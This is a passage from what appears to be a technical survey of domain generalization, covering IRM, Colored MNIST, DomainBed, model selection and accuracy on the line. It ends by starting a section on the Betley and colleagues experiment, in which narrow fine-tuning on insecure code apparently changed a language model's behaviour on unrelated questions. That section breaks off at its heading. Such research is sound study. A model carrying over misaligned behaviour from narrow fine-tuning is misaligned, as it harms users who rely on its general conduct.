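Allowing failures also weakens the guarantee, because more functions remain possible. If a fourth function failed at one of 100 sources and would have an error of 80% at the rural hospital, the guaranteed maximum error would rise from 60% to 80%. Allowing failures makes sense if the developers suspect that a few sources are anomalous, but it could mean ignoring the one source that resembles the target.

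If the hospitals are random draws, the relaxed version gives a stronger result. Every surviving model fails at a share of the population's hospitals no larger than about γ plus a term that shrinks as the number of source hospitals grows. The relaxed version again reduces only the number of patients needed. The number of hospitals must still be large compared with the domain shattering dimension.

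Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that, in the worst case, a labelled sample from the rural hospital does not reduce the amount of source data needed until the sample reaches the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² patients, which is enough to train a classifier on that hospital's data alone. With d = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is about 5,200 patients, ignoring constant factors. Checking a finished model takes far fewer patients. With 400 chosen at random, the standard error of the model's measured error rate at the rural hospital is at most 2.5 percentage points.

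## Invariant risk minimization: a guarantee that rests on causal assumptions

Guarantees for randomly drawn hospitals require data from dozens or hundreds of hospitals, and most developers have only a handful. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) aims to learn more from a few domains by using the differences between them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) with the example of a network that has to tell cows from camels. In the training photos, most cows stand on grass and most camels in deserts, so the network learns to recognize landscapes and misclassifies a cow on a beach. Suppose 80% of the cows are on grass in photos from one country and 90% in photos from another. The difference suggests that grass is only loosely connected with being a cow, but ERM loses this information when it pools the photos.

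### A rule that is best in every domain

A small regression problem from the paper shows what IRM looks for. A quantity X₁ causes Y, which in turn causes X₂. X₁ might be the dose of a toxin, Y the damage to an organ and X₂ a blood marker of that damage:

$$X_1= N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1)$$

Each N(0, v) is a separate source of random noise with mean 0 and variance v. If σ² is 10 in one source domain and 20 in the other, the best linear predictions of Y have these coefficients:

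| Inputs used | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the rule based on X₁ is the same in both domains. ERM uses both inputs and relies mostly on X₂, which is the better predictor in each domain. At a hospital where a faulty machine reports X₂ as a million, ERM's predictions would be wrong by almost a million, while the rule based on X₁ would work as before.

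In general, IRM looks for a representation Φ of the inputs such that one predictor w, applied to Φ, is the best available in every source domain e:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{where } w \text{ minimizes } R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \text{ over all } \bar w,\text{ for every } e$$

Here R_e is the average loss in domain e. Without the condition on w, the problem reduces to ERM. A predictor that meets the condition is calibrated in every source domain.

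Φ is meant to keep the direct causes of the label and drop everything else. Arjovsky and colleagues consider all domains in which those causes have the same average effect on the label, whatever else changes. They show that a predictor is invariant across all these domains exactly when it uses only the direct causes. But the source domains are a small part of that set, so a rule that is the same in three hospitals may still change at a fourth.

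The condition is also hard to enforce, because checking it for a single Φ means solving a separate optimization problem in each domain. The practical version, called IRMv1, multiplies the output of the whole network by a number w, fixed at 1, and adds a penalty if changing w slightly would reduce the loss in any domain:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

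The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, where the task, like that of Wang, Wu and Zhang's coloured digits, is to tell low handwritten digits (0–4) from high ones (5–9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random and coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label for 80% of the images in the first training domain, 90% in the second, and only 10% in the test domain.

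A classifier that uses the digit's shape can be right 75% of the time in any domain. One that uses colour is right 85% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test domain.

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (practical version) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal colour-blind classifier | 75% | 75% |

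ERM mostly learned the colour. Its training accuracy was above 85%, probably because it also memorized some of the flipped labels. IRM's accuracy was 17 points lower than ERM's in training and 50 points higher in the test domain.

The comparison favours IRM, however, because the original experiment chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test domain and ERM's arbitrarily, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* When they repeated the experiment with squared error and random settings, IRM usually still beat ERM. But the IRM network that looked best on the training data did notably worse in the test domain than a predictor that always outputs zero, halfway between the two labels.

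Colored MNIST has no unseen region either. Every domain contains red and green versions of both groups of digits, and only the proportions change. So the test covers spurious features, like the look of a portable scan, but not new kinds of input, like scans of children given to a model trained on adults.

More varied training domains can make IRM unnecessary. In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) used a second training domain where the colour matched the label only half the time. The colour then matches the label in 70% of the pooled images and the digit matches it in 75%, so even ERM should follow the digit when the two conflict. They report that the trained models' accuracy rose roughly in line with the size of the shift between the training domains.

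Whether X-rays resemble the coloured digits depends on where the labels come from. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that when people label images by looking at them, the image causes the label, and the rule linking the two is often stable. ERM then has a good chance of working. If the label comes from a biopsy, the disease causes both the label and the image, and the link between image and label can change from hospital to hospital.

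### Where the practical penalty goes wrong

Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, the digit group and the colour, each coded as +1 or −1 like the label. Suppose a predictor outputs a when the digit and the colour both point to +1, and b when the digit points to +1 and the colour to −1. Opposite inputs give opposite outputs. If the digit is wrong 10% of the time and the colour is wrong with probability β, the penalty for squared error is zero when

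$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)\,b^2=(0.9-\beta)\,a+(\beta-0.1)\,b$$

Both sides are linear in β, so a predictor that satisfies the equation in two domains satisfies it in all of them. Subtracting one domain's equation from another's leaves 0.8(b² − a²) = b − a. So either a = b, which means the predictor ignores colour, or a + b = 1.25. In the second case, one solution is a = 0.96 and b = 0.29, which gives a predictor that depends on colour but still has no penalty.

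Kamath and colleagues set β to 20% and 25% in training and 90% in the test domain. The losses are half the mean squared error, and always answering zero gives 0.5:

| Predictor | a | b | Loss at 20% | Loss at 25% | Loss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| True IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical penalty, fully enforced | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

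The practical version selects the colour-dependent solution because its training loss is lower, but its test loss is higher than ERM's. All three predictors follow the digit when it conflicts with the colour, so they all have a 10% error rate everywhere and differ only in confidence. The third predictor is slightly overconfident when the digit and colour agree and underconfident when they disagree. The penalty doesn't detect this because it tests only whether scaling all the outputs by one number would reduce the loss, and the two errors cancel out.

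More training domains with β below 28% would not help, because the equation already holds for every β. In the original Colored MNIST, with 25% of labels flipped, the second case has no real solution, which explains why the penalty worked there. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on images with 10% of labels flipped, IRM did about as well as ERM instead of worse.

Enforcing the penalty strictly also causes problems with finite samples. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, changing the percentages in three training domains by at most half a point, as sampling noise might, made IRM select the always-zero predictor. Developers therefore need a moderate λ, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

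### Too few domains for the spurious features

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that linear IRM finds a rule that holds in all domains, including unseen ones, if the training domains are numerous and varied enough. For inputs with 100 dimensions and a representation with 10, their proof requires more than 100 training domains. They thought this requirement was pessimistic, since two domains were enough in Colored MNIST. They could not prove a nonlinear version of the result.

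*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a linear model with normally distributed features and unlimited data from each domain. It shows that in this setting, IRM recovers the ideal invariant predictor if and only if there are more source domains than spurious dimensions.

IRM can rely on spurious features, as an example with two hospitals and two such features, A and B, shows. Both features have variance 1. At the first hospital, A averages +2 for sick patients and −2 for healthy ones, while B averages +1 and −1. At the second, A averages +1 and −1, while B averages +2 and −2. Each feature's link to the disease differs between the hospitals, but the sum A + B averages +3 for sick patients and −3 for healthy ones at both. IRM cannot distinguish this sum from a causal feature, and keeps it because using it lowers the training error. At a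 new hospital where both links are reversed, the sum pushes predictions toward the wrong diagnosis.

A third source hospital, where A and B both average ±2, would reveal the problem because their sum would average ±4 there. But with a third spurious feature, some combination of the three would again look stable. With three hospitals, the guarantee covers at most two spurious features, and images probably have many more. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor based only on spurious features can satisfy IRM's condition and have a lower training error than the ideal predictor.

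Their nonlinear result still holds with a few more training domains. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training data and all the features elsewhere. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, this predictor can match the ideal one on all but one in ten trillion training examples, so its penalty is close to zero. In a domain far enough from the training data, it behaves like ERM on almost every input. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed there, its error rate can exceed 97%.

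IRM's penalty depends only on the network's outputs on training data, so it places no direct limit on outputs elsewhere, just as the known rows of a truth table don't determine the missing ones. The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them.

Kamath and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for a finite set of possible inputs. Suppose the domains form a family in which every probability varies analytically with some underlying quantity, which is a strong form of smoothness. Then for almost any two domains, if the true IRM condition holds in both, it holds across the whole family. A finite set of inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so a false grouping is unlikely to look stable by accident, whereas A and B can be combined in infinitely many proportions. Continuity alone is not enough, because a continuous family can behave differently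 outside the range the training data came from.

### When the causal features take new values

Even a developer who knows which features are causal may not know what to predict when those features take values absent from the training data. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) prove this for linear classification in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

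Suppose a disease depends on two findings, each scored from −1 to 1. The true rule is "sick" if 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second is at least zero. At the source hospitals, every patient has either two clearly positive scores or two clearly negative ones, so a rule with the weights swapped also fits all the data. But for a patient with scores of 1 and −1, the true rule gives a sum of 0.2, which means "sick", while the swapped rule gives −0.2, which means "not sick".

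Adding source hospitals with the same kinds of patients would not show where the true boundary lies. According to the theorem, every deterministic method fails in some possible domain if the training data leave a gap between the two groups around the true boundary and the causal features may take new values at the target. Ahuja and colleagues therefore require support overlap, meaning that every value of the causal features at the target must be possible in at least one source domain. Linear regression doesn't need this condition because its exact numerical labels determine the slope, while yes-or-no labels don't determine where in the gap the boundary lies.

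IRM can fail even when the causal features overlap. Suppose a label equals a causal feature that is 0 or 1, and a spurious feature, also 0 or 1 in training, usually agrees with it. The rule "yes if the causal feature plus half the spurious feature is at least 0.75" makes no mistakes in any training domain, so it satisfies IRM's condition. If the spurious feature reaches 2 in a new domain, the rule gives "yes" even when the causal feature is 0. Ahuja and colleagues prove that both ERM and IRM can fail in this way when the causal features contain all the information about the label. Both succeed if the target produces only combinations of features that the sources can produce.

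Their remedy is to prefer the predictor whose output carries the least information, which discards the spurious feature. Adding this preference to ERM reduced the error from 42% to zero in one synthetic test with three domains. But the preference can also discard too much information. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, found that after training on photos, paintings and cartoons, strengthening the preference a hundredfold cut accuracy on sketches from 83% to 44%. They argue that without varied enough training domains, the preference favours simple features such as texture over shape.

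Vuong and colleagues also set out which conditions are necessary for a classifier to be the best possible in every domain, and which are sufficient. It must be the best possible in all the source domains, and its representation must retain all the information about the causal features. Assuming that the sources cover all values of the causal features, being best in the source domains is sufficient when combined with any one of the following:

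- the representation depends only on the causal features;
- the sources cover every combination of causal and spurious features;
- the classifier is also the best possible after every transformation of the inputs that leaves the causal features alone.

With few source domains, developers can't verify any of these. The second leaves no combination of features unseen, and the third requires knowing which transformations are harmless. IRM encourages the first necessary condition and doesn't undermine the other. But Vuong and colleagues see little advantage over ERM when there are few domains, which is consistent with IRM's benchmark scores.

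An invariant rule may also not exist, for instance if radiologists at the fourth hospital count milder cases as pneumonia. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, instead assume that domains with a similar style have similar rules. They train a separate classifier for each source and weight the classifiers using unlabelled inputs from the target. Their error bound shrinks to zero only as the number of source domains grows. A hospital whose images look like the others' but whose radiologists label them differently would violate the assumption.

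### An error bound from a causal diagram

If developers can say in advance what may change, they may be able to calculate how bad the result could be. Suppose a classifier uses both the lungs and the look of the scan. The usual pattern is that sick patients are scanned on portable scanners and healthy patients on fixed ones. The classifier's error is 2% for patients who follow this pattern and 40% for those who don't, so if 10% of source patients break the pattern, the source error is 5.8%. Suppose also that the choice of scanner depends only on the diagnosis, that each error rate is the same for sick and healthy patients, and that only the choice of scanner can change. Then the error at the fourth hospital is at most 40%, which it reaches if every patient breaks the pattern. A classifier that uses only the lungs and has a 10% error would have a better worst case.

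Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, turn this reasoning into a general method. It starts from a selection diagram, which is a causal diagram with arrows for causes and extra marks on the variables whose mechanisms may differ between domains. A mechanism is the process that produces a variable from its causes and random noise. The method finds the highest target error among all sets of causal models that fit the diagram and reproduce the source data. For variables with finitely many values, they prove that this upper bound on target error is tight, so the same data and diagram cannot support a lower one. For larger problems, they represent the mechanisms with neural networks.

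In one of their examples, an effect of the label is safer to use than its causes. Ten yes-or-no causes determine the label, except that noise flips it 20% of the time. A feature W reveals the noise almost perfectly in the source domains but not in the target. Another feature, Z, copies the label 90% of the time and W the rest of the time.

| Classifier uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in the target |
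|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The diagram allows the causes and W to change, but not the mechanism that produces Z. Jalaldoust and colleagues then searched for the worst target domain that fits the diagram. They found one where the first classifier had 90% error, and put the worst case for Z at 5%. However, the example's equations show that the error of Z could come close to 10% in a domain where W nearly always contradicts the label. The search therefore missed the true worst case, and its 5% figure is too low to serve as a guarantee.

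A test on Colored MNIST let the link between colour and label change in any way. The estimated worst-case error was 95% for an ERM network, 65% for an IRM network and 25% for a network trained on grey images, so IRM did worse than random guessing, which has an error of 50%. The method was also used for training, by repeatedly adding data from the worst domain found so far. The first such domain linked green almost perfectly to the high digits and the next one reversed the link, so a classifier that has to do well on both cannot rely on colour.

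To draw the diagram for Colored MNIST, developers have to know that the colour may change and that the link between digit and label will not. IRM was designed to learn this from the data. Data can refute part of a diagram. For example, if the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in another, the mechanism that sets the colour differs between them. But source data can't show that a mechanism shared by three hospitals will also operate at the fourth.

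The method of Jalaldoust and colleagues also assumes that every combination of values has nonzero probability in every domain. If three hospitals X-ray only adults and the fourth treats children, this assumption fails and the bound does not apply.

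## DomainBed: how well methods work in practice, and what theory explains

IRM is one of dozens of methods for domain generalization. Each makes its own assumption about what stays the same across domains. Their inventors tested them with different datasets, networks and tuning procedures, so the published scores were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced a common test called DomainBed and reported new results on it for thirteen of these methods and ERM. None of the thirteen reliably did better than ERM.

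### Seven collections of images

DomainBed consists of seven collections of images, each divided into domains. One domain at a time serves as the target, and the networks train on the others. The table gives the accuracy in the target domain, averaged over all choices of target, for ERM and two other methods. CORAL, which had the highest average of all, penalizes differences between the source domains in the means and covariances of the network's internal features.

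| Collection | How the domains differ | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | 51.5% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| VLCS | Four older photo datasets | 77.5% | 78.8% | 78.5% |
| PACS | Photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 85.5% | 86.2% | 83.5% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product photos, ordinary photos | 66.5% | 68.7% | 64.3% |
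| Terra Incognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 46.1% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| DomainNet | Six styles, including clip art and quick drawings | 40.9% | 41.5% | 33.9% |
| Average | | 66.6% | 67.5% | 65.4% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested every method under the same conditions. Except on the two digit collections, all of the methods started from ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection. For each method and target domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of the method's penalty. They repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in all. No method's lead over ERM was statistically significant.

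Some methods' published advantages over ERM disappeared under these conditions. A method called RSC had a published score of 87.8% on PACS, 2.3 points above DomainBed's ERM result, but scored 85.2% in DomainBed, slightly below ERM. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing ResNet-50 with the smaller ResNet-18 lowered ERM's average from 66.6% to 62.8%.

The ties arise partly because many of the methods are ERM plus a penalty, and they behave like ERM when the random search picks a very weak penalty. A tie therefore doesn't show that the penalty is harmless at full strength. The rankings are also noisy. Under one rule for choosing the settings, CORAL led ERM by 0.1 points in the first version of the study, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020, and by 1.8 points in the final version. The lead grew mainly because CORAL's score on Colored MNIST rose from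 30% to 40%. The 1.8-point lead contradicts the paper's headline claim that no method beat ERM by more than one point.

The result agrees with the proof by Gouk and colleagues about ERM's worst-case rate, though that proof does not predict what happens on cartoons and clip art. A more specific reason, according to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), is that specialized methods do best when the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly between domains, like the colour in Colored MNIST, while most of DomainBed has subtle shifts in many features at once. Even on that paper's version of Colored MNIST, IRM beat ERM by only 72% to 69% with 500 training images and 91% to 90% with 2,000.

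### Choosing a model without the target

Twenty combinations of settings produce twenty networks, and the developers have to pick one. In ordinary machine learning they would pick the one that does best on held-out data from the distribution they care about. In domain generalization they have no such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

| Rule for choosing the settings | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
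|---|---|---|---|
| Best on held-out images from the source domains | 66.6% | 67.5% | 65.4% |
| Best on a source domain left out of training | 63.2% | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| Best on labelled images from the target | 68.7% | 69.2% | 66.9% |

The first rule assumes that the target resembles the sources, so the company with three hospitals would set aside some patients from each. The second rule assumes that all domains come from one meta-distribution, so the company would set aside one whole hospital at a time. The second rule did worse, though it sounds closer to the real problem, and more than half of ERM's drop in accuracy came from Colored MNIST. One disadvantage is that every trial network trains on one domain fewer than the final network, which matters a lot when there are only two or three sources.

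The third rule is cheating, since it uses target labels, but it shows how much model selection matters. Nine tenths of ERM's gain under this rule came from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 67.7% and ERM 57.8% under this rule, while both scored about 52% under the first. So some of the twenty IRM networks had largely learned to ignore colour, but nothing in the source domains identified them, because relying on colour improves accuracy there. Similarly, for the tissue images in an earlier section, the colour treatment that worked best at the training hospitals was far from the best at the new one.

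Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. But any such rule relies on an assumption about how the target domain relates to the source domains, and they don't claim to know which rule is right.

### Testing the theory on 12,000 networks

If ERM does about as well as any other method, we might still be able to use theory to predict when it will do well. Vedantam and colleagues tested this on about 12,000 ERM networks, trained on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS with many different settings. They used half of each target domain to calculate the theory's quantities and the other half to measure the error.

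The bound they tested, from Ben-David and colleagues, has three terms:

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_S(h)+d(S,T)+\lambda$$

The first term is the error on the source domains. The second, the divergence, is large when a classifier can easily tell source images from target images using the network's internal features. The third, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single function in the class can reach on the two domains. Calculating λ requires labels from the target domain.

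The bound held but was loose because the divergence was large. λ was generally small, so a single function could have had low error on both domains, but the networks hadn't learned features that make the domains look alike.

A loose bound could still be useful if it ranked the networks correctly by target error. Vedantam and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a quantity's ranking of the networks matches the ranking by target error exactly and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

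| Quantity | What it requires from the target | Rank correlation with target error |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms, in three versions of the bound | Labelled images | 0.22 to 0.51 |
| The same without λ | Unlabelled images | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Source error alone | Nothing | 0.71 |
| Fisher alignment | Unlabelled images | 0.44 |
| Entropy of the network's answers | Unlabelled images | 0.73 |

Source error alone was a fairly good guide, but adding the divergence removed most of its predictive value. This can happen when a network's features reveal which hospital a scan came from but its final layer ignores that information. The divergence is then at its maximum, though the network may still work well at the new hospital. Vedantam and colleagues also cite work showing that λ can rise when training forces the divergence down.

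No theory supports the measures in the last two rows. Fisher alignment compares the parameters that most affect a network's outputs on source images with those that most affect them on target images. Entropy is high when a network spreads its probability over many answers, and networks with higher entropy on the target images tended to make more mistakes on them. Entropy predicted these mistakes slightly better than source error did overall, but only because of the rotated digits (0.85 against 0.74). On VLCS and PACS, source error predicted them better. A third measure, how strongly the outputs react to small changes in the image, had a correlation of 0.83 on the rotated digits and about zero on the other two collections. Vedantam and colleagues present these measures as leads for future theory, not as tools to rely on.

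Later results support their caution. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that predict a model's accuracy in a new domain from unlabelled data. Most did well on artificial shifts, such as corrupted images, but generally failed on natural ones. It also reports failures where the groups in the data involve a strong spurious correlation, where a warning of low accuracy would be most useful.

So the claim that domain generalization works needs qualifying, but the claim that it does so without theory is largely right for this bound. The best predictor that uses no information from the target is the source error, which developers would have looked at anyway.

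### Has the model seen the target before?

Scores on DomainBed have risen since 2021, mainly among methods that start from CLIP. CLIP networks are trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images to place images and matching descriptions close together in a shared space. They can classify an image without further training by picking the label whose description ("a photo of a dog") is closest to it.

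*Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on the five DomainBed collections that don't consist of digits. The best, CLIPood, averaged 78.1%. ERM from the same starting point averaged 65.5%, not much above the 63.3% it averaged on those collections in the 2021 study from a much weaker starting point. CLIP with no further training averaged 71.5%, so ordinary training on the source domains had made the network worse at the target. Most of the successful methods prevent this by keeping the network close to its pretrained state or by averaging its weights over the course of training.

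The target domains may also not be new to CLIP, since a web-scale collection contains plenty of sketches and clip art. To test how much this matters, Teterwak and colleagues looked up each test image's nearest neighbour among the 400 million pretraining images. A close neighbour helped only a little. A much better predictor of success was how well CLIP aligned the image with its correct label before any further training, measured by the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the image and the label's description.

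They then split the test images at an alignment of 0.21, the point where accuracy starts to climb. They discarded images below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text.

| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
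| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| MIRO + MPA, a combination of two older methods | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on the target as well | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Every method did far worse on the poorly aligned images, where CLIPood no longer outperformed the older combination. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly rely on what the model learned in pretraining and learn few new general features from the source domains.

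The table supports this only in part. Poorly aligned images are also harder to classify, since even a network trained on the target falls from 91.0% to 75.8% on them. And an image far from its correct label is by definition one that CLIP is likely to get wrong, so the drop in the first row is close to automatic. It is more informative to compare CLIPood with the network trained on the target, in the last row. CLIPood is 6.3 points behind on the well-aligned images and 18.7 points behind on the others. Most of both gaps comes from the wildlife cameras of Terra Incognita, where CLIPood recognized 20% of the poorly aligned images and a network trained on the target recognized 83%. Without Terra Incognita, the gaps are 0.4 and 7.6 points, so the pattern remains but is weaker. On Office-Home, CLIPood slightly beat the network trained on the target even for poorly aligned images.

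Training on the source domains also helped. CLIPood scored 9 points higher than CLIP alone on the poorly aligned images and about 6 points higher on the rest.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023; conference version 2024) argues that part of the difficulty comes from how methods are tested. The usual definition of domain generalization requires an unseen target but doesn't restrict pretrained weights, which can leak information about the target. According to Teterwak and colleagues, the paper recommends pretraining without labels, because a network pretrained on labelled photos of dogs has already learned part of the task if the test includes dogs. The paper also objects that the definition covers only one target domain. DomainBed tunes every method separately for each target, whereas a company selling to many hospitals would normally ship the same model to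 all of them.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted that the collections were realistic tests, because anyone who needed to classify cartoons would label a few. They suggested hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more realistic.

### Accuracy on the line

The strongest evidence that practice is more orderly than theory comes from a different kind of experiment. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues collected more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a line. R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for:

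| Familiar data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | A new test set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new test set collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras at other locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models without pretraining | Cameras at other locations | 63 | 0.536 |

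The line appears after a probit transform, which replaces an accuracy p with the number z for which a standard normal variable is below z with probability p. This stretches the region near 100%. If the line for some shift subtracts 0.5 from z, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data has about 78% on new data, and one with 95% has about 87%. The loss is predictable, and the better model stays better. On CIFAR-10, longer training, more data and different settings all moved models along the line.

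The general bounds only limit how far apart the two accuracies can be, so they don't predict a line. Mania and Sra propose that a line results if each example is about as likely in the new data as in the old, and if a more accurate model rarely gets wrong what a less accurate one gets right. Teney and colleagues summarize this explanation in the paper discussed below. A developer without data from the new domain can't check either condition, because both depend on that domain as well as the old one.

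Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, the most striking in Camelyon17, a dataset of tumour images from five hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they were trained on ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new one. The spread remained after averaging ten training runs of each model. Pretraining on ImageNet did not narrow it, and strong random alterations to the training images only partly reduced it.

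### When better models do worse

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite relationship on the same tumour images. Teney and colleagues retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, for between one and ten passes through the data, with ten random seeds each. For nearly all ten networks, longer training improved accuracy at the known hospitals and reduced it at the new one, though the changes at the known hospitals were small. The trend became obvious when they added classifiers trained with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features from one another. Some of these were slightly less accurate at the known hospitals but much more accurate at the new one.

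Earlier studies could easily have missed this downward trend. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the fully trained ERM models, with all ten networks together, the trend disappeared and the points formed a roughly vertical band. They also found inverse relationships of varying strength in four of five further datasets, including one made by pasting cut-out photos of birds onto backgrounds of land or water.

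The scanner example from the previous section shows when to expect which pattern. The classifier that relied partly on the look of the scan had an error of 2% for patients who followed the usual pattern of scanner use and 40% for the rest, against 10% for everyone with the lungs-only classifier. If a share q of the patients break the pattern, the first classifier is better as long as

$$0.02(1-q)+0.40\,q<0.10$$

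which holds when q is below about 21%. At the source hospitals q is 10%. At a new hospital where q is 15%, the first classifier still wins, with an error of 7.7%, and the two accuracies rise together as they should on the line. At a hospital where q is 50%, its error is 21% and the order is reversed. A benchmark made only of hospitals like the one with 15% would rank the scanner-dependent classifier first every time.

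Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, turn this observation into a general argument against the benchmarks. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They also check the leading datasets, including those in DomainBed and WILDS, and find that most still show accuracy on the line. On their account, ERM's good record on these datasets is weak evidence that it avoids spurious features, because the datasets contain no shift that would lower a model's accuracy for using them.

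*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) describes a classifier for collapsed lungs that had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. If the test hospital's scans also come mostly from treated patients, the tube is a useful clue there too, and relying on it raises the benchmark score. But the classifier matters most for undiagnosed patients, who have no tube.

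Averages can hide such patients even inside a standard test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that searches a test set for groups of images on which better models do worse. It found large groups, sometimes more than half the set, with correlations as low as −0.9. Such a search can be expected to find some negative correlations by chance, but the researchers report that the images in these groups share recognizable features. Grouping the images that models most often get wrong gives a correlation near zero.

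Accuracy on the line is still a real pattern. If most real shifts resemble the ones in the benchmarks, then improving accuracy on familiar data is good practical advice, and a benchmark designed to make the pattern fail would overstate the danger. The disagreement is about how often harmful shifts occur in use, and datasets collected for convenience can't settle it. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which change many correlations at once without any researcher choosing which.

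### What a record of success supports

A good record on DomainBed, or a close linear fit across hundreds of models, supports a forecast. If a company's models have followed the same line at a dozen new hospitals, the company can reasonably expect its next model to follow it at the next hospital, provided that hospital is like the others. The forecast may well be more accurate than any bound, which could easily exceed 50% error for the same hospital.

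A forecast is still weaker than a bound, which holds wherever its stated conditions do. A forecast depends on the new domain being similar to the old ones in whatever way matters, and people can't always recognize that similarity in advance. In Camelyon17, five hospitals in one country used the same kind of slide, yet accuracies ranged from 50% to 95% for models that had looked equally good. DomainBed's domains also aren't a random sample from any population, so the earlier calculation that 59 passes limit the failure rate to 5% does not apply to them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare the assumptions behind each method to a scientific theory such as Newton's gravitation, which can survive attempts to refute it but can't be proved. CLIP-based methods have so far passed tests mostly on common objects in styles that are plentiful on the web. Those results are a fair basis for predicting how the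 methods will handle another such style, but the same methods have already failed on wildlife camera images, and none of the tests included children's X-rays.

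## Language models fine-tuned on a narrow task: behaviour on unrelated questions

No training set covers everything people might ask a chatbot, so developers rely on good behaviour carrying over to new questions. They also often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further on a small set of examples of one task, and expect its other behaviour to stay much the same. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a case where fine-tuning changed that other behaviour a great deal.

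### The insecure-code experiment

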